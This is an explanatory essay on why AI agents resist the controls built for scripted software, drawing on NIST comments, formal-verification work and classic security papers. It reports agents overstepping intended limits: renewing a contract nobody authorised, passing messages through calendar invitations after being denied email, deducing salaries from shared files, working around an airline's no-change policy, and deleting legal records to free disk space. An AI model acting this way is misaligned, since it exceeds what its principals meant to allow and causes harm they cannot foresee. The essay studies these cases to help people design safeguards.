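# Why AI agents need safeguards beyond those built for deterministic software

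## What separates an agent from scripted software

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, through other software, to complete a task that a person or organisation gives it. Companies use agents to fix code, answer customers and pay bills, work they used to leave to staff or conventional programs. An agent works out its own steps, while a conventional program, or scripted software, follows steps that its developers wrote in advance. Engineers designed most of their methods for keeping software safe for programs of the scripted kind.

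OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process invoices. All three pay a routine invoice, but they handle the work differently. The employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and stops to think if something looks odd. The program checks each invoice against fixed rules and pays the ones that match. The agent reads the invoice and related emails, chooses which of its tools to use, and carries on when some of the information is missing.

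Suppose a company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. An employee processing the invoices sees that renewing would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone else. A scripted program has no rule for renewals, so it stops. An AI agent may correctly infer that keeping the service running helps with the invoices, and try to pay for the renewal.

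That payment could pass every check, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But those checks were presumably meant for bills for things the company had already agreed to buy. Renewing the subscription means signing a contract, with legal consequences, and nobody authorized the invoice agent to do that. For OpenAI, the deciding question is whether the renewal is part of the agent's task. Its guide recommends limiting the agent's authority to that task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

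The example makes the employee and the conventional program look a little better than they are. Many employees would renew a cheap subscription without asking anyone, and the program would also pay if the signing company sent a renewal invoice that matched its rules. But an auditor could find the program's mistake by reading those rules before the program ran. The agent has no such rule to read, because nobody wrote "renew whatever the work depends on"; the agent inferred it from the task.

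### The parts of an agent

The AI company Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, that "agent" has no settled definition, but said agents have in common that they determine what actions to take and then take them. Anthropic was responding to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. The invoice program does not fit this description because its actions are not discretionary.

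A tool is a function that the model can call, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a vendor or making a payment. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes the tool's name and the details, such as the vendor and amount, in a fixed format. Separate software called the harness, which NIST calls scaffolding, reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the harness stops it at a limit. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, describes most agents as little more than language models using tools in a loop. A harness may add its own restrictions, but OpenAI warns that having one does not isolate an agent from the machine it runs on.

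*Agentic Software* (2026) defines traditional software as software whose decision logic engineers must write in full before the system receives any input. When such a program surprised its operators, they could trace the path from input, state and code to output, as the security researcher Dykstra points out in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). An agent, by contrast, may start from a goal instead of a procedure. Its next step can depend on the wording of the request, the documents it has retrieved, the tools available and everything that has happened so far in the task.

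In security practice, a control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a system. The approved-vendor list is a control, and so is a payment log that somebody reviews every Monday. Scope, another security term, means the actions and systems that the person giving a task meant to allow, whether or not they said so. Part of the scope is usually unstated, so the renewal could be out of scope even though every setting permitted it.

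A threat model describes how a system could cause harm and which controls are meant to prevent it. For an agent, OpenAI wants the threat model to connect the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise. For the invoice agent, that would include writing down that it can reach the payment system, that an email about a lapsing subscription can change its plans, and that its task does not include agreeing to new contracts. The first is easy to write, but the other two require somebody to have considered subscriptions in advance.

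### Repeatable and bounded are different things

Randomness and difficulty of control are separate properties, and a system can easily have one without the other, but explanations of why agents are hard to control often begin with randomness. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) told NIST that agents, unlike traditional software, face risks from "non-deterministic reasoning", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The software trade group BSA went further and attributed the difficulty of governing agents with rule-based controls to their "non-deterministic behavior", Cybersecurity Dive reported in March 2026.

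The first property is determinism. A system is deterministic if the same input and the same state always give the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as

$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the state of the process at step $k$, $x_k$ is the input, and $f_k$ is the rule that turns them into the next state. If the same $s_k$ and $x_k$ can lead to different next states, the step is non-deterministic.

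The second property is open-endedness, which means that nobody can list in advance the situations a system will meet and the actions it may take in them. The formula describes what happens when an input arrives, but it doesn't specify whether anyone could have listed the possible inputs beforehand.

A random-number generator that returns a whole number from 1 to 6 is non-deterministic, but it is easy to bound. A developer can test how the rest of the program handles each of the six outputs, and a one-line check catches anything else. Rules work well on random software when someone can list the possible outcomes. A $500 payment limit works equally well on a program that picks its amounts at random.

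Language models are non-deterministic in ordinary use, partly because they normally pick each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. Developers can turn off the draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the likeliest token, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers sent one of Alibaba's Qwen models the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

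A model's answers to the same prompt can differ because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions in the model's calculations. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also slowed the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it.

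So a perfectly repeatable model is available to anyone willing to wait. If the invoice agent ran on one, then given the same invoices, emails and notice about the subscription, it would try to renew 1,000 times out of 1,000. This would help an investigator afterwards, because replaying the recorded run would reproduce the mistake. It would help very little with writing rules beforehand, because the person writing them would still have to think of a lapsing subscription. In the formula, $f_k$ would be fixed, but nobody would have written it as rules a person can read or have a list of the $x_k$.

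Determinism also doesn't guarantee that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. If one line of an email is reworded, the agent may act differently. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that in the environments researchers use to test agents, web pages change between runs and online services return varying responses. Real deployments vary more, so an agent working on live systems may seldom meet exactly the same input twice. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to specification: conventional security assumes that somebody can define acceptable behaviour precisely before release, but an agent's behaviour takes shape while it runs, from model output, retrieved content, tool results, memory and often vague user requests.

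An agent's possible tool calls are finite, but a list of them would be too long to use. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) acknowledges that there is no absolute open-endedness, and that even agents whose behaviour appears unbounded are bounded in their implementation. Yet an agent with ten tools and twenty steps can call those tools in 10<sup>20</sup> different sequences, before counting the different inputs to each call. Even a complete list would not settle which calls are acceptable, because that depends on the situation, and nobody can list every situation. For example, the same call to the payment tool is right for a bill for printer paper and wrong for the renewal.

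How open-ended a system is depends on its design. Anthropic's 2024 guide separates workflows, in which developers fix the path in code and call a model at set points, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow that only asks a model to sort each invoice into "pay", "query" or "reject" is non-deterministic and will sometimes sort an invoice wrongly, but it has three outcomes and a developer can plan for each. The guide recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or hardcode a path. Open-endedness is therefore a large part of an agent's value, and removing all of it would leave a company with deterministic software.

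Randomness can still be harmful, because an agent that behaves well in one run may behave badly in the next. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that testing a model only in a single deterministic mode can give a false sense of security, since dangerous but improbable outputs may never appear in that mode. But much variation does not matter. Two runs of a coding agent can produce different code that behaves identically in every respect the company cares about, and Mandl and colleagues treat such results as equivalent. BSA's better complaint, made elsewhere in its comments, is that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. This difficulty comes from the open-endedness of agents, so fixing the arithmetic would not remove it.

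### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

People can design controls only for dangers they have thought of. The dangers they haven't thought of are usually called "unknown unknowns", a term that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, popularised at a Pentagon press briefing on February 12, 2002. He distinguished the things we know and the things we know we do not know from "the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers had already been using the terms for decades. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker sorted the technical problems of new weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and by 1969 the aerospace industry had shortened the second to "unk-unks".

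In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld says he first heard a variant from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Its members worried that when intelligence briefers lacked information about an activity, they inferred that it had not happened. The memoir defines a known unknown as a gap in knowledge that we are aware of and that the right questions might fill, and an unknown unknown as a gap we are unaware of.

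Runaway execution occurs when an agent repeats some action over and over, running up costs or disrupting a service. OpenAI includes it in a list of eight classes of attack and failure to test for, alongside better-known ones such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads). A team deploying an agent knows that runaway execution is possible, but not whether it will happen, when, or on which task. The team can still cap the number of steps in advance, and the cap will work whatever sets off the loop.

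Anthropic's comments to NIST include an example of an unknown unknown. A company gives an agent no access to email. The agent needs to pass on a message, finds that it can edit calendar entries, and puts the message in the description of a one-on-one meeting invitation. If the people who set up the agent thought of the calendar only as a place to keep appointments, they would have had no reason to restrict or monitor calendar edits, and their tests would not have covered them.

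Something similar happened in a customer-service test of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's account. The airline in the test did not allow changes to basic economy flights, but it let passengers change cabin class and allowed flight changes on other kinds of ticket. So the model upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. The correct response under the grading scheme was a refusal, so the model was marked down, though Anthropic's announcement described the move as creative problem solving. Once someone had noticed the workaround, stating explicitly that the policy was meant to block every route to a change was enough to stop it.

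A seasoned travel agent might have spotted that route at once. A failure is an "unknown unknown" relative to particular people at a particular time, and here those people are the ones responsible for the system, since they decide which controls it gets. Their colleagues may know things they don't. The magazine Aerospace America uses "unknown knowns" for knowledge that exists somewhere in an organisation without anyone consciously recognising it, and an office worker who has slipped notes into meeting invitations for years has that kind of knowledge about the calendar. The trick remains an unknown unknown for a security team that has never heard of it, but a team that has read Anthropic's example can now restrict calendar edits, or at least log them.

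## What controls on scripted software guarantee and where the guarantee stops

Restricting calendar edits would be an ordinary control, of a kind companies have used on scripted software for decades. Nearly all such controls start with someone writing a list of acceptable inputs, permitted actions, access rights or test cases. The control guarantees something about the items on the list, and the guarantee is useful to the extent that the list matches what the company wants. For scripted software, the match is often good.

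### Five everyday controls

A scripted program that issues refunds for an online shop might take requests consisting of an order number, an amount and a reason code. Input validation rejects any request that lacks the form the developers specified, such as an eight-digit order number, a positive amount no larger than the price, and one of six reason codes. The rest of the program then never has to handle a negative refund or a fragment of code typed into the order field. The developers assume that a request in the right form can only ask for things they planned for, which is close to true for three short fields. If the shop replaces the program with an agent that reads customers' emails, the expected form becomes "text". Validation can still check the length and file type, but it would accept both an email asking for a refund and one that also asks for a replacement and a delivery to the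 neighbour's house, because both are valid text.

An allow-list names the permitted items and blocks everything else. For example, a refund program may send money only to the card that paid for the order. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains why designers should list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If they forget an entry on an allow-list, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains, whereas a forgotten entry on a block-list lets something through and perhaps nobody notices. Allow-lists work on agents too, since an agent can't use its tools to pay other cards if none of those tools can do so. But the list's writer assumes that each entry is acceptable whenever the program uses it. With a script, a reviewer can check that assumption by reading every line of code that sends money.

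With role-based access, administrators define roles such as clerk and supervisor, attach permissions to each role, and assign accounts to roles. This guarantees, for example, that a clerk's account cannot approve a refund above $100. It assumes that whoever holds a role will use its permissions for the role's work. Employers hold people to this with contracts, training and the threat of dismissal, and a script does only what its code specifies. An agent in the clerk role gets the clerk's permissions, but no employment contract or fixed code constrains how it uses them.

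Regression tests are stored inputs with expected outputs, which developers rerun after every change to see whether the change broke anything. A pass guarantees the right output only for the stored inputs. Applying the result to other inputs assumes that the program treats similar inputs alike, which developers can check in a script by reading the code. If all refunds under $100 go through one branch, for example, a test at $40 is good evidence about $60. An agent may take different actions in response to two emails that mean the same thing, so a pass on one is weaker evidence about the other.

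Under change control, a new version of a program goes live only after somebody other than its author has approved it. This guarantees that the running version is on the list of approved versions, and it assumes that behaviour changes only when the version does. Anthropic described two ways this assumption can fail with agents, in the same comments to NIST that contain the calendar example. An agent may save a mistaken inference to its own memory and treat it as settled from then on. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can also change what the tool does after a company has approved it. Neither event produces a new version for anyone to review. A wrong price table can wreck a scripted shop without any change to the code, so careful companies put their configuration files under change control as well, but they could hardly do the same for every email an agent reads.

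### Counting the cases

Suppose the refund program makes eight yes-or-no checks before it pays, such as whether the order exists, whether the item has come back, and whether the 30 days are up. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations of answers. A tester can run all of them in a morning, and if those eight answers alone determine what the program does, the tester has covered everything it can do.

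An agent that takes 30 steps and has 20 tools to choose from at each step can produce

$$20^{30} = 2^{30} \times 10^{30} \approx 1.07 \times 10^{39}$$

different sequences of tool calls. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years, and this leaves out whatever the agent writes into each call.

The number of cases the agent can face does not by itself rule out guarantees about its behavior. A function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is roughly a third as many cases as the agent has. Engineers can still prove the function correct for all pairs at once, from the way it handles each digit and carries to the next.

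The same method works on an agent for some properties. Suppose the harness keeps a running total of the agent's refunds and refuses any refund that would push the total above $1,000. The total starts at zero, and each step either leaves it unchanged or raises it to an amount the harness has already checked, so it never exceeds $1,000, however many steps the agent takes. This proof covers infinitely many sequences of steps and requires no information about the model, because the harness, which is scripted software, enforces the limit.

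### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs. An engineer describes the program mathematically, states a property, and proves that the program always has it. The result has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad S(x, P(x))$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $P(x)$ is what the program does on input $x$, and $S$ is the specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a position paper, draws the contrast with testing: a proof holds across the entire input domain, while a successful proof of the opposite gives a concrete case in which the code violates its specification.

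Until recently, formally verifying a program took years of expert work, so hardly anyone did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with a partner, Theorem, in which the model Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code. The collaboration also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source code, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

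EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. In these theorems, $X$ is every input smaller than 64 megabytes. $P$ is the compiled test program, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor (an open chip design) with Linux, a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. $S$ is a normal exit, with no crash, failed assertion or memory-safety error such as writing outside allotted memory. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker checked them against the stated properties. The work took a few weeks.

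The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, while the number of possible sequences for the 30-step agent, 10<sup>39</sup>, has only 40. These proofs therefore cover far more cases than the agent would require, so the number of cases cannot be the obstacle.

The proofs cover only 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call into the libraries, so other functions in the same libraries may still have bugs. The model also excludes programs with several threads. A photo library that turned every picture upside down without crashing could still satisfy the theorem. Software engineers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools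 detect. Covering 123 libraries in a few weeks was presumably feasible because "does not crash" means the same thing for a photo library as for a font library. To prove that pictures come out the right way up, someone would first have to specify which way up each picture should be.

A proof also depends on everything underneath the program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports an AI-assisted proof about xv6, a small operating system of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, some 240 for each line of the system, and it assumes that the proof checker and the hardware model are correct. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the hardware model. A blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing found a buffer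 overflow, a memory error, in the runtime of Lean, the language the proof was written in. The theorem about the zlib code could still be true, because the overflow was outside that code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing the program faithfully and choosing what to prove. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of service, so they have an interest in saying so, but their examples are good. In one, from the benchmark SysMoBench, Claude was asked for a formal model of the protocol code in Etcd, a database, and returned roughly the textbook version from the original paper on the protocol. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

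In another example, researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3<sup>x+2</sup> is nine times 3<sup>x</sup>. The system translated the statement into formal language but declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would be right to accept the proof, because the translated statement is true.

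Cryptography suits formal proof unusually well because the mathematics defines the right answer. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a system for verifying production cryptographic code. Tools translate the code into Lean mechanically, and AI provers write the proofs. The provers depend on existing libraries for the mathematics that the code is checked against.

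### The missing specification

A company would most like to prove that its agent does, roughly, only what the user would have authorised, but nobody has stated that property formally. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to sort out a customer's complaint about a broken laptop. A refund is surely fine, and a $20 voucher probably is. Sending a new $900 laptop before the old one comes back might be fine for a customer of ten years. A written promise that the shop will cover any lost data is probably not, although it costs nothing at first. The manager could judge each of these actions when they saw it, but did not list them in advance and might not have been able to.

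Someone can always write a narrower specification, such as "refunds never exceed the price paid", and prove it. The proof is useful, but it doesn't cover the promise about the data, and nothing in it shows that this promise was left out.

AI could write the specification as well as the proof, but its record so far is mixed even where a correct answer exists. Tolmach and Klaus cite one agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but rendered only 60.5% of them faithfully. Graders in that study could compare the formal version with a written original. A specification of "what this manager would have authorised" often has no written original to check against, and the manager may not have decided yet.

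Like agents, most scripted software has no formal statement of intent, which is why it has logic bugs. But a reviewer who knows what the shop wants can at least check a script's code against it. With an agent, the reviewer would have to check a few billion numerical parameters instead.

### Permitted steps, unauthorised result

Most of the controls above examine one action at a time. The harness checks a tool call against the allow-list and the role, lets it through, and moves on to the next. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the actions in a task, the controls establish that each one is permitted. What the user cares about is whether the whole course of action is acceptable, and the one doesn't follow from the other:

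$$\text{permitted}(a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{permitted}(a_n) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \text{authorised}(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The message in the calendar invitation is a small example of this. The administrator gave the agent no email tool. If the purpose was to save on software licences, the calendar message does no harm. If the purpose was to keep the agent from contacting people, the administrator wanted to control the flow of information but only restricted one tool. The agent can still send people messages by writing them in invitations, which the calendar system is allowed to send to guests.

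In Anthropic's other example, a company bars an agent from its human-resources system, but the agent works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Suppose a budget gives a five-person team a payroll of $620,000, and four offer letters in a shared folder add up to $500,000. The agent can subtract to find that the fifth person earns $120,000, though none of the documents it opened contains that figure. Anthropic points out that the agent had permission to read every document, so technically there was no breach of confidentiality. Such cases are also hard to classify under official definitions of a security incident.

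Neither problem is new. In 1973, Butler Lampson described how a program could leak data through channels that nobody built for communication, such as the bill it generates for its user. In the late 1970s, Dorothy Denning and colleagues showed how to extract one person's record from a database that answers only questions about groups, by requesting two totals that differ only by that person and subtracting one from the other. In those cases, though, somebody had to want the secret and devise the method, or write a program to do it. An agent may come upon the method while preparing next year's budget. Anthropic attributes the harm to the same ability that makes agents useful, which is finding ways to do a task that the user did not spell out.

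A curious person with the same access could also have done the subtraction. That suggests moving the offer letters to prevent the salary case, but someone must first notice that the letters, the budget and the team list can be combined to work out salaries.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and undecidability

Security engineers' standard safeguard against excess access is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder, who included it among eight design principles in their survey, valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It is therefore useful even when there is no attacker, and in that respect it fits agents well.

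Limiting access to what a job needs requires knowing those needs in advance. For the refund program, an engineer can read the code, list the files and services it touches, and remove access to the rest. An agent's needs depend on the route it takes. If the administrator grants too little access, the agent gets stuck on the first unusual case, but enough access for unusual cases is more than it needs for the usual ones. Even a minimal grant can allow more than it seems to. The calendar agent may have had exactly the access that scheduling requires. An administrator could let it change a meeting's time but not its description, though the title and location are text fields too.

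*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 note by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about a program that did damage using a permission it properly held. About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff had given it permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could store them. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

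According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the operating system's access check worked, since the compiler did have the right to write to the billing file. But the compiler acted on two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and used its own to do something the customer had no right to do. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. If customers must supply a token instead of a file name, they cannot direct the compiler to the billing file unless they already have access to it.

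Whether capabilities help with agents depends on whose authority the agent uses. If the employee who asked for the budget could not open the offer letters but the agent could, the agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and running it with only the employee's rights would have fixed the problem. If the employee could open all the documents, the agent used no authority that the employee lacked, and capabilities would have changed nothing. They also would not have prevented the renewal of the signing service in the invoice example, because the agent used its own payment rights for what it took to be its own task.

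*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system it models, whether the system is safe with respect to a given right. The paper represents a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or by creating a new file with its own column. A system is safe with respect to a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it. People sometimes cite this theorem, usually as proof that trying to guarantee controls on software is hopeless.

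The proof uses the table of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. Each row of the table represents a square, and the rights in that row record the square's symbol and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the tape needs another square, a command creates another row. The commands are designed so that a particular right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any given machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

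This theorem supports only limited conclusions about agents. It rules out a single method that works for every system, but engineers can still analyse particular systems or restricted families of them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman themselves gave a decision procedure for systems in which each command makes only a single change. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a fast one for another family. Systems whose commands cannot create new rows or columns can also be analysed in principle, because the table has finitely many possible states and a computer can search them all. The theorem predates AI agents by decades and applies to ordinary operating systems, so it cannot explain why agents are harder to control than scripts.

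Most importantly, the theorem concerns who can acquire a right, and the calendar agent didn't acquire any. An agent that cannot create accounts or grant permissions cannot change the table of rights, so it is easy to show that it is safe in the theorem's sense. It can still send the message out in a calendar invitation. Undecidability matters more for an agent with administrator access to a company's cloud systems, because that agent can create accounts and pass on rights. Even there, restricting what the agent may create would probably be more useful than worrying about undecidability.

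### Four contrasts between software and agents

In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told NIST that agents differ from traditional software in specification, traceability, detection and patching. They are broadly right, but their comparison table makes traditional software look better than it is.

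On specification, they reasonably write that an agent's behaviour comes from billions of parameters and that nobody can observe its decision boundaries directly. They also write that explicit logic defines how traditional software behaves, and that developers can see its decision boundaries and test them exhaustively. But exhaustive testing is infeasible even for a 64-bit adder. Developers can instead read the code and sometimes prove that it has certain properties. The table also lists varying outputs as a difference, but this matters less than it seems to, because an agent that always gave the same output for the same input would be just as hard to specify.

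Traceability means being able to follow a failure back to its cause. In traditional software the cause is in particular lines of code, while a model's behaviour is spread across its parameters, with no chain of cause and effect to inspect. The agent as a whole is easier to trace, because the harness can log every document the agent read and every tool it called, as Hayum and colleagues recommend. An investigator of the salary case could probably establish in an afternoon that the agent read the budget and the offer letters and then did a subtraction. It would be much harder to establish why the agent treated the subtraction as acceptable. The reasoning that agents usually write out as they work may help, but it is not a record of the underlying computation.

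The contrast on detection is the weakest of the four, because traditional software, like an agent, can produce subtly wrong output that looks legitimate. Traditional failures are supposed to leave discrete traces, but a logic bug may leave none. For more than a decade, Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, hundreds in all, over cash shortfalls, relying on Horizon, an accounting system that could show shortfalls where none existed. An agent differs because its wrong output can look right when every step it took was permitted, so even a careful search for forbidden actions will find nothing.

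In CNAS's table, engineers patch traditional software line by line and confirm the fix by testing, while retraining a model gives no assurance that a fix carries over to other contexts. In practice, patches to traditional software can also fall short. When the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, patched a severe flaw in December 2021, the first patch was incomplete and they released several more before the end of the month. Some repairs to agents, on the other hand, are narrow and easy to test. Blocking the description field in calendar invitations takes a line or two in the harness, and a tester can quickly confirm that it works. CNAS's contrast does hold for getting the model to stop passing messages by routes the administrator would object to, because testing the calendar gives little assurance about the comment box in a shared spreadsheet.

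## Why harm from a legitimate assignment is harder to foresee than an attack

Most threat models start with an attacker, because defenders can use the attacker's goals to work out where to look. But an agent can also do harm during a legitimate assignment, meaning a task that an authorised person gives it for an acceptable purpose. Nobody wants that harm, so defenders need another way to guess where it will happen.

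### How a threat model narrows the search

A threat model for an external attack usually has five parts: an asset, an adversary, the adversary's aim, an entry point, and a boundary crossing that a defender can detect. Suppose a company wants to protect its payroll. The asset is the table of employees' bank account numbers. The adversary is a criminal group, and it aims to have next month's salaries paid into its own accounts. The most likely entry point is a fake login page sent to one of the three people who can edit the table. The boundary crossing is a login from a device that none of the three has used before.

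Each part reduces what the company has to guard against. A thief who wants salaries has little use for the marketing department's photos. The company can give three people stronger logins, set an alert for new devices, and call any employee whose account number changes.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) turns this into a procedure. Assessors rate each adversary's capability, intent and targeting on scales from very low to very high. Knowing the intent and targeting helps them narrow down which events to consider, and they can drop any event that no identified adversary could cause. Assessors may pick the wrong adversary, and real attackers often surprise their victims, but even a wrong guess gives the company a finite list of things to check.

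### An assignment in four stages

Suppose a sales manager at the same company tells an agent to send the monthly sales report to the regional heads by 9 a.m. The disk is full, so the report won't save. The agent finds 40 gigabytes of old data exports in a folder where it has permission to delete files. It deletes them, saves the report and sends it at 8:40. Four months later, the company's lawyers look for those exports, which were the only record of the prices in a dispute with a customer.

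The problem starts with an incomplete instruction. The manager named the report, the recipients and the deadline, but gave no guidance on deleting files because the manager had not thought about them. At this stage the threat model has no adversary and no hostile aim, since everyone involved wants a sales report. Even the lowest rating on NIST's scale of intent describes somebody who seeks to usurp, disrupt or deface an organisation's systems.

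The agent already has an account and a reason to use it, so there is no entry point to guard. A monthly task may go well eleven times and then become dangerous because of an obstacle such as a full disk. NIST uses the term "predisposing condition" for a circumstance that makes harm more likely, such as a building's location on a flood plain. A full disk could be one, as could an expired password, a slow server or a colleague on holiday, and each might lead the agent to a different course of action.

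When an agent improvises on a legitimate assignment, it can cause harm without exceeding its permissions, so there is no violation to detect. For example, an agent may have permission to delete files in a folder because it clears out its own temporary files there every month. If it deletes other files in that folder, the log shows the usual account deleting files in the usual place.

The harm falls on something that was not on the list of assets to protect. Nobody at the company, except perhaps a lawyer who knew about the dispute, would have named a folder of old exports as worth protecting, and the manager had no reason to consult a lawyer about a sales report.

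Without an adversary to analyze, an assessor can still start from assets and impacts, which NIST's guide also allows. The company asks which losses would harm it most and works backwards from them. This helps protect the payroll table against thieves, agents and burst pipes, but it is much less useful for the exports, whose value only a few people had noticed.

### Thirty messages or 970

In its comments to NIST, Anthropic gives an example in which the agent meets no obstacle. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either.

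Some invented numbers show how far apart the two readings are. Let $M$ be the 600 messages from last month and $P$ the 400 from that person, with 30 messages in both groups. The user wanted the agent to delete $M \cap P$, which is 30 messages. The agent deleted

$$|M \cup P| = 600 + 400 - 30 = 970$$

messages. The user has lost 940 messages they wanted to keep, of which 570 are recent ones from other people and 370 are older ones from that person.

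The agent's reading arguably fits the wording better, because repeating "all emails" suggests two separate groups. Anthropic still doesn't count the wording as a user error. People do write like this, and an agent that handles email will receive many such requests.

A limit on deletions would not separate this case from one in which the user wanted every message deleted, because the two differ only in what the user meant. A cap of 500 per task would have saved 470 of the 970 messages, but it would also block a user who wanted them all gone, and a cap of 1,000 would have allowed every deletion. An alert for bulk deletion would not separate the two cases either.

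Being right most of the time doesn't solve this either. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user wants both groups deleted. If it deletes both, it will wrongly delete an average of 0.05 × 940 = 47 messages per request. If it takes the narrow reading and is wrong, 940 unwanted messages stay in the mailbox and the user has to ask again. A bin that keeps deleted messages for 30 days makes the broad reading less dangerous if the user notices the mistake in time, but they might not miss the 370 older messages for a year.

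### What NIST's definitions leave out

Anthropic uses this example, along with the calendar and salary cases, to argue that NIST's security guidance has no category for harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned. It says NIST assumes, in its texts on securing AI, that harm comes from either an outside adversary or a person deliberately misusing the system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and its guidance on misuse excludes accidents in a footnote. NIST named misaligned goals in its April 2024 draft on the risks of generative AI, but not in the final version that July. Anthropic accepts that each of these boundaries was reasonable on its own terms.

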